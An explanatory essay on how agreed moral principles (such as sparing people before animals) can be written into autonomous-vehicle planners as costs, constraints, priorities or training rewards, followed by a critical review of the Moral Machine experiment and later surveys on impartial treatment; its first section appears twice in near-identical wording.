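# Encoding agreed moral principles in autonomous vehicles: what is easy and what is hard

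## What does it mean to put a moral principle into a driving system?

In an autonomous vehicle, software does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Its developers have to decide in advance how it will behave towards everyone else on the road, including how close it may pass to a cyclist, how fast it may approach a crossing, and what it does when no manoeuvre will prevent a collision. Human drivers make these decisions in the moment and may differ from one another, whereas a fleet of cars running the same software applies one set of answers everywhere. Large surveys, of which the Moral Machine experiment is the best known, have found wide agreement on some of the answers, for instance that a car should spare people before animals. Turning such an agreement into something that driving software can carry out takes further work, and is much harder for some principles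 than for others.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a two-lane street when a dog runs out ahead of it from between parked cars. A cyclist is riding level with the car on its right, and oncoming traffic fills the lane on its left. The car can brake in its lane, which may mean hitting the dog, or it can brake and steer right, which would probably save the dog but would take the car into the cyclist's space. The risk to pets is real. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported a few recent deadly incidents involving pets and the driverless taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

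Most people, asked about this case, would probably tell the car to protect the cyclist. That is a preference, meaning what people say they want. A principle is a general claim about what is right, such as that human life comes before animal life. People can argue for or against it, and majority support in a survey is at most one of those arguments. A rule is an instruction that software can execute, and the principle about human and animal life does not yet contain one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives "maintain clearance from pedestrians for all times" as an example of a driving rule. This is closer to something software can execute, but a computer needs a distance in metres to check whether the car is complying, and the principle is compatible with both one metre and two. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior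 Specification using Rulebooks*, note that engineers can set a clearance threshold by hand or estimate it from driving data so that the car adapts to local custom. An estimated threshold reflects what drivers in that place do, which may not be what anyone there thinks is right.

### From sensors to steering

The information available to the driving system, meaning the sensors and software that drive the vehicle, determines what a rule can refer to. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate stages, beginning with sensing. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars use lidar (a laser scanner) to capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras to read street signs and traffic-light colours, and radar, which works through rain, fog and dust,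 to track speeds. The software also compares these measurements with a stored map to locate the car.

Next, the software picks out separate objects, estimates the position and velocity of each, and classifies it as a car, cyclist, pedestrian or perhaps an animal. It then predicts how each object will move over the next several seconds. For the dog, it predicts a range of possible paths, since the dog may run on, stop or turn back.

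Next, a part of the driving system called the planner compares possible trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point along it. In the example, the candidates would include braking hard in the lane, braking gently in the lane, and several ways of braking while steering right. A control stage then converts the chosen trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

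The cycle then starts again with fresh measurements, many times a second. The required rate depends on speed. In *SBAMP* (2025), a paper on motion planning, a simulated vehicle moving at only 1 metre a second needed a new plan at least every half metre, which meant two plans a second (the paper's method managed about 60). A car at 50 km/h covers half a metre in 36 milliseconds, so the same spacing would require about 28 plans a second. The planner therefore handles the choice between dog and cyclist through a long run of small revisions, each based on slightly better information, whereas a survey respondent chooses once. The early revisions may determine whether a hard choice arises at all.

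Many newer systems do not keep the stages apart. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network learns from examples to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how Tesla adopted this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, removing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Waymo also uses a learned driver, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the model still produces explicit objects and trajectories, and that a separate layer of onboard software checks the trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, defends this caution by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view because its rivals rely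 on single networks. The difference matters here because a rule about cyclists needs a place in the software where cyclists are represented explicitly.

### Four ways to encode a principle

Planners commonly work with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a score, the lowest being chosen. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a simple one for following a lane:

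J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's predicted path and the desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum penalises drifting off the path, the second penalises jerky steering, and the weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each penalty counts. If engineers raise C₂, the car steers more gently but may drift further from the desired path.

This formula takes on moral content when engineers add a term for the risk to other people, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Engineers also have to weight the harms, for example by counting harm to a cyclist as 1,000 times harm to a dog. Suppose, using invented figures, that braking leaves a 60% chance of hitting the dog and no chance of hitting the cyclist, while steering right leaves a 10% chance of hitting the dog and a 0.2% chance of hitting the cyclist.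 If harm to the dog counts as 1 and harm to the cyclist as w, braking scores 0.60 and steering scores 0.10 + 0.002w, and the car picks the lower score. With w at 100, steering scores 0.30 and the car steers towards the cyclist. With w at 1,000, steering scores 2.10 and the car brakes. The choice switches at w = 250. Both settings rank people far above dogs, so the principle that people come first isn't enough to decide between them. The designers also have to set a trade-off rate, which is how much of one harm they accept to avoid a given amount of another.

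Engineers can also write the principle as a hard constraint, a condition that rules out a trajectory whatever its other merits, such as "discard every trajectory that comes within one metre of a cyclist". Gerdes and Thornton give two reasons for preferring constraints where the stakes are very unequal. First, a cost function could give hitting a pedestrian a million times the weight of an abrupt turn of the wheel, but weights of such different sizes interfere with the computation and can produce erratic or extreme commands. Second, a formula that trades pedestrians against smooth steering, at whatever rate, misrepresents the designers' intention that the car should avoid the pedestrian however abrupt the steering has to be. Gerdes and Thornton also compare the two forms to moral theories. Cost functions resemble consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results,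 and constraints resemble deontology, the view that some duties hold regardless of the results.

A strict priority is a ranking in which any gain on the higher aim outweighs every gain on the lower one. Philosophers call this "lexical priority". An example instruction might be "choose the trajectory with the least risk to people, and compare risks to animals only where trajectories tie". It uses no weight, so no one has to pick a number between 100 and 1,000. It puts trajectories in order, whereas a hard constraint rules some out. Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, built their method around such rankings, which they call rulebooks.

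The remaining way to put a principle into a driving system is through the rewards and penalties used to train a learned driver, such as "subtract 1,000 points whenever the simulated car touches a cyclist". Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. In the first, the network learns to copy competent human drivers. In the second, it practises on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and reward signals push it towards wider safety margins and smoother driving. Waymo also trains its driver with rewards and penalties in a simulator. A principle introduced this way shapes the car's tendencies, but it may not be written in any line of code, so an inspector would have to infer it from how the car behaves. Training can also introduce principles that nobody agreed to. Copying people reproduces their biases, as Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge, so if drivers habitually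 pass cyclists too closely, the network learns to do the same in the first phase.

A system can combine these forms. Waymo puts fixed limits on a learned driver. Gerdes and Thornton want to treat collision avoidance as a constraint and most traffic laws as costs, since human drivers already weigh those laws against other aims.

### Inputs and verdicts

A rule in any form needs inputs that the car can measure. Gerdes and Thornton discuss Noah Goodall's earlier example of a car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. One moral objection is that this punishes people for wearing helmets. A practical objection is that the car would have to detect the helmet and estimate how it would affect the injury. Gerdes and Thornton suggest replacing "harm" with "collision" in the rules. The car can predict a collision from positions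 and speeds, whereas an injury also depends on posture, the angle of impact and much else that the sensors may miss. They admit that, under a rule against hitting pedestrians, the car will sometimes cause heavy property damage to avoid a slight injury that society might have counted as the smaller loss.

A rule also has to cover every case the car meets, including those in which the car has already broken it. Censi and colleagues treat a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. Suppose the function for a 45 km/h speed limit returns 0 below the limit and 1 above it. If the car has to exceed the limit, a second at 46 then scores the same as a minute at 90. If the function instead returns the time spent above the limit, a shorter violation scores better, and multiplying that time by the excess speed also penalises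 going faster. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A planner using that measure avoids hitting anyone if it can, and otherwise reduces its speed as much as possible.

The main weakness of hard constraints is that they may exclude every possible trajectory. Gerdes and Thornton call this a dilemma in the mathematical sense, because no combination of steering and braking satisfies all the constraints, yet the car must still do something. The usual remedy when the planner finds no solution is to replace each constraint with a very high penalty for violating it, with higher penalties for the constraints that matter more. This brings back the ranking or weights that the designers hoped to avoid.

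### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

Most dilemmas in the mathematical sense are harmless. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, adding to the obstruction for everyone behind it. If the boundaries are softer, the car goes around the obstacle when that is safe, using the other lane or the shoulder. The dilemmas in the surveys are a much narrower kind, in which someone will suffer harm whatever the car does and the only choice is who.

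Situations like that are rare, and critics cited by Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) doubt that autonomous vehicles will meet them in routine operation. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, the researchers study a more ordinary case. A car carrying a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The car can stay behind and make the passenger late, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lines illegally to give the cyclist more room. None of these options need hurt anyone, but each distributes risk, delay and discomfort differently. The 18 experts interviewed consistently put safety first and were flexible about the rule against crossing the lines.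 Twelve of them were academics, and the researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, so the result reflects informed opinion and doesn't establish a consensus in the field.

Every choice of speed, following distance and lateral position affects how risk is divided between the car and other road users. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tried to measure this in 683 simulated scenes of turning, merging and motorway driving. They compared a planner that minimised only the car's own risk with one that also weighed the risk to others. The second planner raised the car's risk by roughly 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, whereas real ones would, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

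## What does it mean to put a moral principle into a driving system?

An autonomous vehicle's software does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Its developers have to decide in advance how it will behave towards everyone else on the road, including how close it may pass to a cyclist, how fast it may approach a crossing, and what it does when no manoeuvre will prevent a collision. Human drivers make these decisions in the moment and may differ from one another, whereas a fleet of cars running the same software applies one set of decisions everywhere. Large surveys, the best known being the Moral Machine experiment, have found wide agreement on some of these decisions, for instance that a car should spare people before animals. Developers must still turn such an agreement into something that driving software can carry out, which is much harder for some principles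 than for others.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a two-lane street when a dog runs out ahead of it from between parked cars. A cyclist is riding level with the car on its right, and oncoming traffic fills the lane on its left. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the dog, or brake and steer right, which would probably save the dog but take the car into the cyclist's space. Real incidents have involved animals too. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported a few recent deadly ones involving pets and Waymo's driverless taxis.

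Most people would probably say the car should protect the cyclist. That is a preference, meaning what people say they want. A principle is a general claim about what is right, such as the claim that human life comes before animal life. People can argue for or against it, and majority support in a survey is at most one argument in its favour. A rule is an instruction that software can execute, and this principle does not yet contain one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists "maintain clearance from pedestrians for all times" among its examples of driving rules. This is closer to something software can execute, but a computer needs a distance in metres to check whether the car is complying, and the principle does not determine whether that distance should be one metre or two. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior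 Specification using Rulebooks*, note that engineers can set a clearance threshold by hand or estimate it from driving data so that the car adapts to local custom. An estimated threshold reflects what local drivers do, which may not be what anyone there thinks is right.

### From sensors to steering

What a rule can refer to depends on the information available to the driving system, meaning the sensors and software that drive the vehicle. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate stages, beginning with sensing. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars use lidar (a laser scanner) to capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras to read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar, which works through rain, fog and dust,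 to track speeds. The software also compares these measurements with a stored map to locate the car.

In the next stage, classification, the software picks out separate objects, estimates the position and velocity of each, and labels it as a car, cyclist, pedestrian or perhaps animal. It then predicts how each object will move over the next several seconds. For the dog, it predicts a range of possible paths, since the dog may run on, stop or turn back.

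Next, a part of the driving system called the planner compares possible trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point along it. In the example, the candidates would include braking hard in the lane, braking gently in the lane, and several ways of braking while steering right. A control stage then converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

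The cycle then starts again with fresh measurements, many times a second. In *SBAMP* (2025), a paper on motion planning, a simulated vehicle moving at 1 metre a second needed a new plan at least every half metre, or two plans a second (the paper's method managed about 60). A car at 50 km/h would need about 28 plans a second to keep the same spacing. The planner therefore keeps making small revisions as new information arrives, whereas a survey respondent chooses between dog and cyclist once. The early revisions may determine whether the planner faces a hard choice at all.

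Many newer systems combine the stages. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, having learned from examples how to connect them. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how Tesla adopted this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, removing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Waymo also uses a learned driver, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the model still produces explicit objects and trajectories along the way. A separate onboard software layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, defends this caution by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial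 interest in that view, since its rivals rely on single networks. The difference matters for encoding principles because a rule about cyclists needs software that represents cyclists explicitly.

### Four ways to encode a principle

Planners commonly work with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a score; the planner takes the trajectory with the lowest. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a simple one for following a lane:

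J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's predicted path and the desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum penalises drifting off the path, the second penalises jerky steering, and the weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each penalty counts. If engineers raise C₂, the car steers more gently but drifts further from the path.

This formula has no moral content until engineers add a term for the risk to other people, where risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Each harm needs a weight, and one weight might count harm to a cyclist as 1,000 times harm to a dog. Suppose, with invented figures, that braking leaves a 60% chance of hitting the dog and no chance of hitting the cyclist, while steering right leaves a 10% chance of hitting the dog and a 0.2% chance of hitting the cyclist. If harm to the dog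 counts as 1 and harm to the cyclist as w, braking scores 0.60 and steering scores 0.10 + 0.002w. With w at 100, steering scores 0.30 and the car steers towards the cyclist. With w at 1,000, steering scores 2.10 and the car brakes. The decision switches at w = 250. Both weights rank people far above dogs, so the principle that people come first isn't enough to decide between them. The designers must also set a trade-off rate, which is how much of one harm they accept to avoid a given amount of another.

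Engineers can also write the principle as a hard constraint, which rules out a trajectory whatever its other merits, such as any trajectory that comes within one metre of a cyclist. Gerdes and Thornton give two reasons for preferring constraints when one outcome matters far more than another. A cost function could give hitting a pedestrian a million times the weight of an abrupt turn of the wheel, but weights of such different sizes disrupt the computation and can produce erratic or extreme commands. Trading pedestrians against smooth steering, at any rate, also obscures the designers' intention that the car should avoid the pedestrian however abruptly it has to steer. Gerdes and Thornton liken cost functions to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and constraints to deontology, the view that some duties hold regardless of the results.

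A strict priority, which philosophers call "lexical priority", ranks one aim above another so that any gain on the higher aim outweighs every gain on the lower one. For example, the instruction might be "choose the trajectory with the least risk to people, and compare risks to animals only where trajectories tie". This uses no weights, so nobody has to pick a number between 100 and 1,000. Unlike a hard constraint, a strict priority ranks trajectories without ruling any out. Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, built their method around such rankings, which they call rulebooks.

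In a learned driver, a principle can enter through the training signal, which is whatever the training process rewards or penalises. For example, the process might subtract 1,000 points whenever the simulated car touches a cyclist. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers. It then practises on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, while reward signals push it towards wider safety margins and smoother driving. A principle learned this way shapes how the car tends to drive, but there may be no line of code that states it, and an inspector would have to infer it from the car's behaviour. The network can also learn principles that nobody agreed to. Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge that copying people reproduces their biases. If drivers habitually pass cyclists too closely, the network will learn to do the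 same.

These forms can be combined. Waymo puts fixed limits on a learned driving model, and Gerdes and Thornton favour constraints against collisions and weighted penalties for breaking traffic laws, since human drivers already weigh those laws against other aims.

### Inputs and verdicts

However engineers write a rule, it needs inputs that the car can measure. Gerdes and Thornton discuss an example from Noah Goodall, a writer on machine ethics, in which a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. This raises a moral objection, that it penalises people for wearing helmets, and a practical one, that the car would have to detect the helmet and estimate how much difference it makes to the injury. Gerdes and Thornton suggest replacing "harm" with "collision" in the rules. The car can predict a collision from positions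 and speeds, whereas an injury depends on posture, the angle of impact and much else that the sensors may miss. They admit that, with this change, the car will sometimes do heavy damage to property to spare a pedestrian a slight injury, even where society might have counted the injury as the smaller loss.

A rule must also specify how to judge every case the car meets, including those where full compliance is no longer possible. Censi and colleagues treat a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the car has to exceed it. If the function returns 0 below the limit and 1 above it, a second at 46 km/h is rated the same as a minute at 90. If it returns the time spent above the limit, the shorter violation is rated as less serious, and multiplying that time by the excess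 speed also penalises driving faster. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A planner using that measure avoids hitting anyone if it can, and otherwise slows the car as much as possible.

Hard constraints work least well when they conflict, because together they may rule out every possible trajectory. Gerdes and Thornton call this a dilemma in the mathematical sense, because no combination of steering and braking satisfies all the constraints, yet the car must still do something. A common remedy is to replace each constraint with a very large penalty when the planner finds no solution, with larger penalties for more important constraints. This reintroduces the weights that the designers hoped to avoid.

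### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

Most conflicts between constraints are benign. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, adding to the obstacle for everyone behind it. If the boundaries are softer, the car drives around the obstacle, using the other lane or the shoulder, when that is safe. The dilemma in the surveys is a much narrower case, in which someone will be harmed whatever the car does and the only question is who.

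Situations like that are rare. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites critics who doubt that autonomous vehicles will meet them in routine operation, and it studies a more ordinary case. A car carrying a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty for now, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The car can stay behind and make the passenger late, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lines illegally and leave the cyclist more room. None of these options has to injure anyone, but each distributes risk, delay and discomfort differently. The 18 experts interviewed consistently put safety first and were flexible about crossing the lines. Twelve of them were academics,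 and the researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, so the findings are informed opinion, not a consensus of the field.

Every choice of speed, following distance and lateral position can shift risk between the car and other road users. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tried to measure this in 683 simulated scenes of turning, merging and motorway driving. They compared a planner that minimised only the car's own risk with one that balanced it against the risk to other road users. The balancing planner raised the car's risk by roughly 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. Unlike real traffic, the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

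Small shifts of this kind matter because the cars repeat them so often. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator figures in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). By the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities and preparing to open in London and Tokyo, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The largest service in China is Baidu's Apollo Go, which competes with WeRide and Pony.ai, among others, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Suppose a planner's settings moved a one-in-a-million chance of injury per ride from passengers to cyclists. Even if no car faced a dilemma, we should expect one or two more injured cyclists from September's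 California rides alone.

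## Which moral preferences about crashes do people share?

Public opinion is one possible guide for whoever chooses how a driverless car divides risk between passengers, cyclists and everyone else. The largest study of it is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which ran on a public website from June 2016. Each visitor saw a driverless car whose brakes had suddenly failed, with pictures of two possible outcomes. The car either stayed on course and killed one group of characters, or swerved and killed a different group. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million of these decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

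### How the Moral Machine worked

The Moral Machine's scenarios varied nine factors at once. Six concerned the characters: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or elderly, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare the characters. Each session had 13 scenarios, two on each of the six character factors and one entirely random, and the software shuffled the situational factors throughout. Ordinary surveys test two or three such factors, because each extra one greatly increases the number of respondents needed. The Moral Machine drew on about 26 million possible scenarios.

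The way the researchers matched the two groups limits what the results can show. In the scenarios about species, both sides had the same number of characters, between one and five. A visitor might choose between three people and three dogs, but would face one person against five dogs only by chance, in the random scenario. A strong preference for people in the species scenarios therefore doesn't show how many animals visitors would consider equal to one person. In the scenarios about numbers, the software put identical characters on both sides and then added between one and four more to one side, so choosing to spare the larger group never meant preferring one kind of person to another.

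Every question was a forced choice between two outcomes, with no way to decline or to treat both sides equally. Whichever group the car hit was certain to die, and the visitor knew exactly who was in it. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

### What the results measure

To compare the nine factors, the researchers calculated a difference in probability for each. For age, they subtracted the probability that visitors spared the older characters from the probability that they spared the younger ones, averaging over everything else that varied between scenarios. The difference was 0.49, where 0 would mean that visitors ignored age and 1 that they always spared the younger side. Since sparing one side meant killing the other, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger side about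 75% of the time.

Only the preferences for sparing people over pets and for sparing more lives over fewer were stronger than the preference based on age. The paper shows these two as bars on a chart without printing their values. Visitors also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally and, to a lesser degree, women and fit people. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course.

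A figure like 0.49 is an average over decisions, not the share of people who hold the preference. Visitors would have produced almost the same figure if they had all saved the younger side three times in four, or if half had always saved it and the other half had ignored age. A designer would want to know which is true, because if half the public ignores age, people have not agreed that age should count.

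The researchers also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult man or woman, and a baby in a stroller was the most likely to be spared. The cat ranked lowest, followed by the criminal and then the dog. Visitors therefore spared the dog more readily than the criminal, even though the preference for people over animals was the strongest in the survey. Noah Goodall, whose example of the helmeted motorcyclist appeared earlier, called putting dogs before criminals unethical in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

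### Differences between people and between countries

492,921 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and none reversed the direction of an effect. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, although women's preference was stronger.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues gave each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents a profile of nine scores, then used a statistical procedure to group countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule. Respondents in the Southern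 cluster had a much weaker preference for people over pets than respondents elsewhere, and stronger preferences for the young, for women and for people of high status. Respondents in the Eastern cluster cared much less about sparing the young. The preference for saving more lives was stronger in individualistic cultures than in collectivist ones.

These comparisons are relative, because the researchers rescaled each effect by how much countries differ on it before grouping the countries. A country can score far below the average and still favour people over pets by a wide margin, so the clusters don't show that anyone in the Southern group puts pets first. The clusters are still evidence against treating the global averages as a universal code. In his review article *Enter Technico*, the technology ethicist Hölzer (2025) adds that no African cluster emerged because few people in African countries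 took part. He also asks whether manufacturers would need a different version of the software for each country, which can't be determined from the surveys.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

A more basic doubt is whether forced choices let people express their views. Someone who thinks the car should ignore gender can't say so if the only answers are to kill a man or to kill a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited American and British samples that roughly matched the national populations in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 2,352 people. Each question covered one factor and asked what programmers should make self-driving cars do. About half the participants chose between two answers, while the others had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

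Participants offered two answers reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern, so the change of sample and format cannot explain the different results among those offered three. With two answers, 87.7% chose to save women over men. With three, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally, and 77.3% chose equal treatment regardless of age. The preference for people of high status also shrank, from 79.7% to 12.7%, according to Hölzer's figures.

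Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the method of asking affects the results, but objected to the wording. The first two answers described the car as killing one group to save another, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Fewer people would choose the third policy if it were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal characteristics such as age, sex, health or status. With this wording, large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). For age, however, support fell to 61.1%, and on half of the questions it fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points.

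The result was different for illegal crossing. In the second study, a narrow majority of participants (53.1%) favored unequal treatment, preferring to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. One explanation is that people can choose whether to cross against a signal, but not their age or sex. But in the Moral Machine data, respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing, presumably because they see more of it.

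After their 13 decisions, visitors to the Moral Machine could also move a slider for each factor, for example between a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues report the settings of 585,531 users. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course versus swerving. For species, number of lives, age and lawful crossing, the settings leaned clearly to one side. Visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the scenarios, but set the slider for social status to treat both groups alike.

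The slider data also have weaknesses. The software started each slider at an estimate of the user's preference, based on that user's forced choices, and people often leave a setting near where they find it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the users who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This check helps, but a user can move a slider a little and still be influenced by its starting point. The users were also the same self-selected visitors who had just made 13 forced choices.

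### What "equally" would mean

Even if a large majority of people want equal treatment, a programmer learns little about what a car should do in a crash. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate this with a car that is heading towards a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. The car could choose between them at random, which would give each the same chance of surviving. It could also stay on course and kill the woman. She would then have no chance of surviving, but her sex would have played no part in the decision. Paulo and colleagues think most people want impartiality, which they define, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, as excluding a certain kind of consideration from a decision. Impartiality rules out some ways of choosing between the man and the woman, but the car still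 needs a further rule to determine what it does.

They then asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Besides saving one or the other, each dilemma had a third answer, a specific impartial rule, which was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Participants chose the impartial rule in 90% of cases for gender and 74% for status, most readily when the rule was to stay on course. For age, they chose it in only 41% of cases and chose to save the child in the other 59%.

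With 102 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain, and Paulo and colleagues warn that the different wording makes comparison with Bigman and Gray's results difficult. Still, support for ignoring age differed widely between wordings. It was 77.3% when the answer was simply to treat people equally, 61.1% when the answer mentioned killing, and 41% when it described how the car would select whom to kill. Many people may approve of impartiality between young and old in general, but stop approving once they see that it can mean running over a child. If so, many respondents have no settled opinion for either the forced choice or the equality option to capture.

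### A disputed figure on saving more lives

The number of lives is a different kind of factor, because a car can count people without knowing anything else about them. In Bigman and Gray's terms, it is a structural feature of the situation. It is therefore important to know whether people still prefer to save more lives when they can choose equal treatment, but two published accounts of Bigman and Gray's results contradict each other on this.

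In a 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair write that 17.9% of participants chose equal treatment, while 81.6% wanted to save as many lives as possible. They call the preference for saving the larger group perhaps the book's most important finding. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, believes they reversed the figures. By his reading of the supplementary data, 81.6% of participants in the second study preferred equal treatment and 17.9% preferred to save more lives. He presents this as a possible misreading and asks for clarification.

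The rest of the published record fits Paulo and Kirchmair's version better. Awad and colleagues, who compared the supplementary tables of both studies, state that equal treatment was the most frequent answer to every question except the one about many versus few people. Bigman and Gray write that the only substantial change between their first and second studies concerned lawfulness. If Hölzer's figures were right, the share choosing equal treatment on the question about many versus few people would have risen from a minority to more than four in five, and Bigman and Gray would probably have mentioned so large a change. Hölzer also says the second study introduced the equality option, although the first study already had it. If he did copy the table correctly, it conflicts with the article it accompanies.

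The third answer in the second study was that the car should ignore personal characteristics, and the size of a group is not a personal characteristic. If the question about numbers used the same wording, a participant could have chosen this answer while still wanting the car to save the larger group. A high percentage for equal treatment would then be weak evidence against a preference for saving more lives. The percentages remain in dispute, but most participants probably wanted to save more people, and the slider settings also support this.

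In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only structural features, such as how many people it would save, while the other also considered personal characteristics, and 89.9% preferred the first. The study shows that people reject the use of personal characteristics, but it doesn't test whether they want the car to count lives, because both cars did.

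### From a shared preference to a rule

Even a perfect measurement of opinion would not settle what the car should do. Hölzer notes that data on moral intuitions may show how people judge without showing that their judgments are justified. Critics have also questioned whether these particular opinions deserve much authority.

The Moral Machine's respondents may not represent the public, because it was a viral online game and people chose whether to take part. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They suggest that the sample resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. Those people's preferences may interest a manufacturer, but the cars expose every pedestrian and cyclist in a city to risk, including those who will never ride in one.

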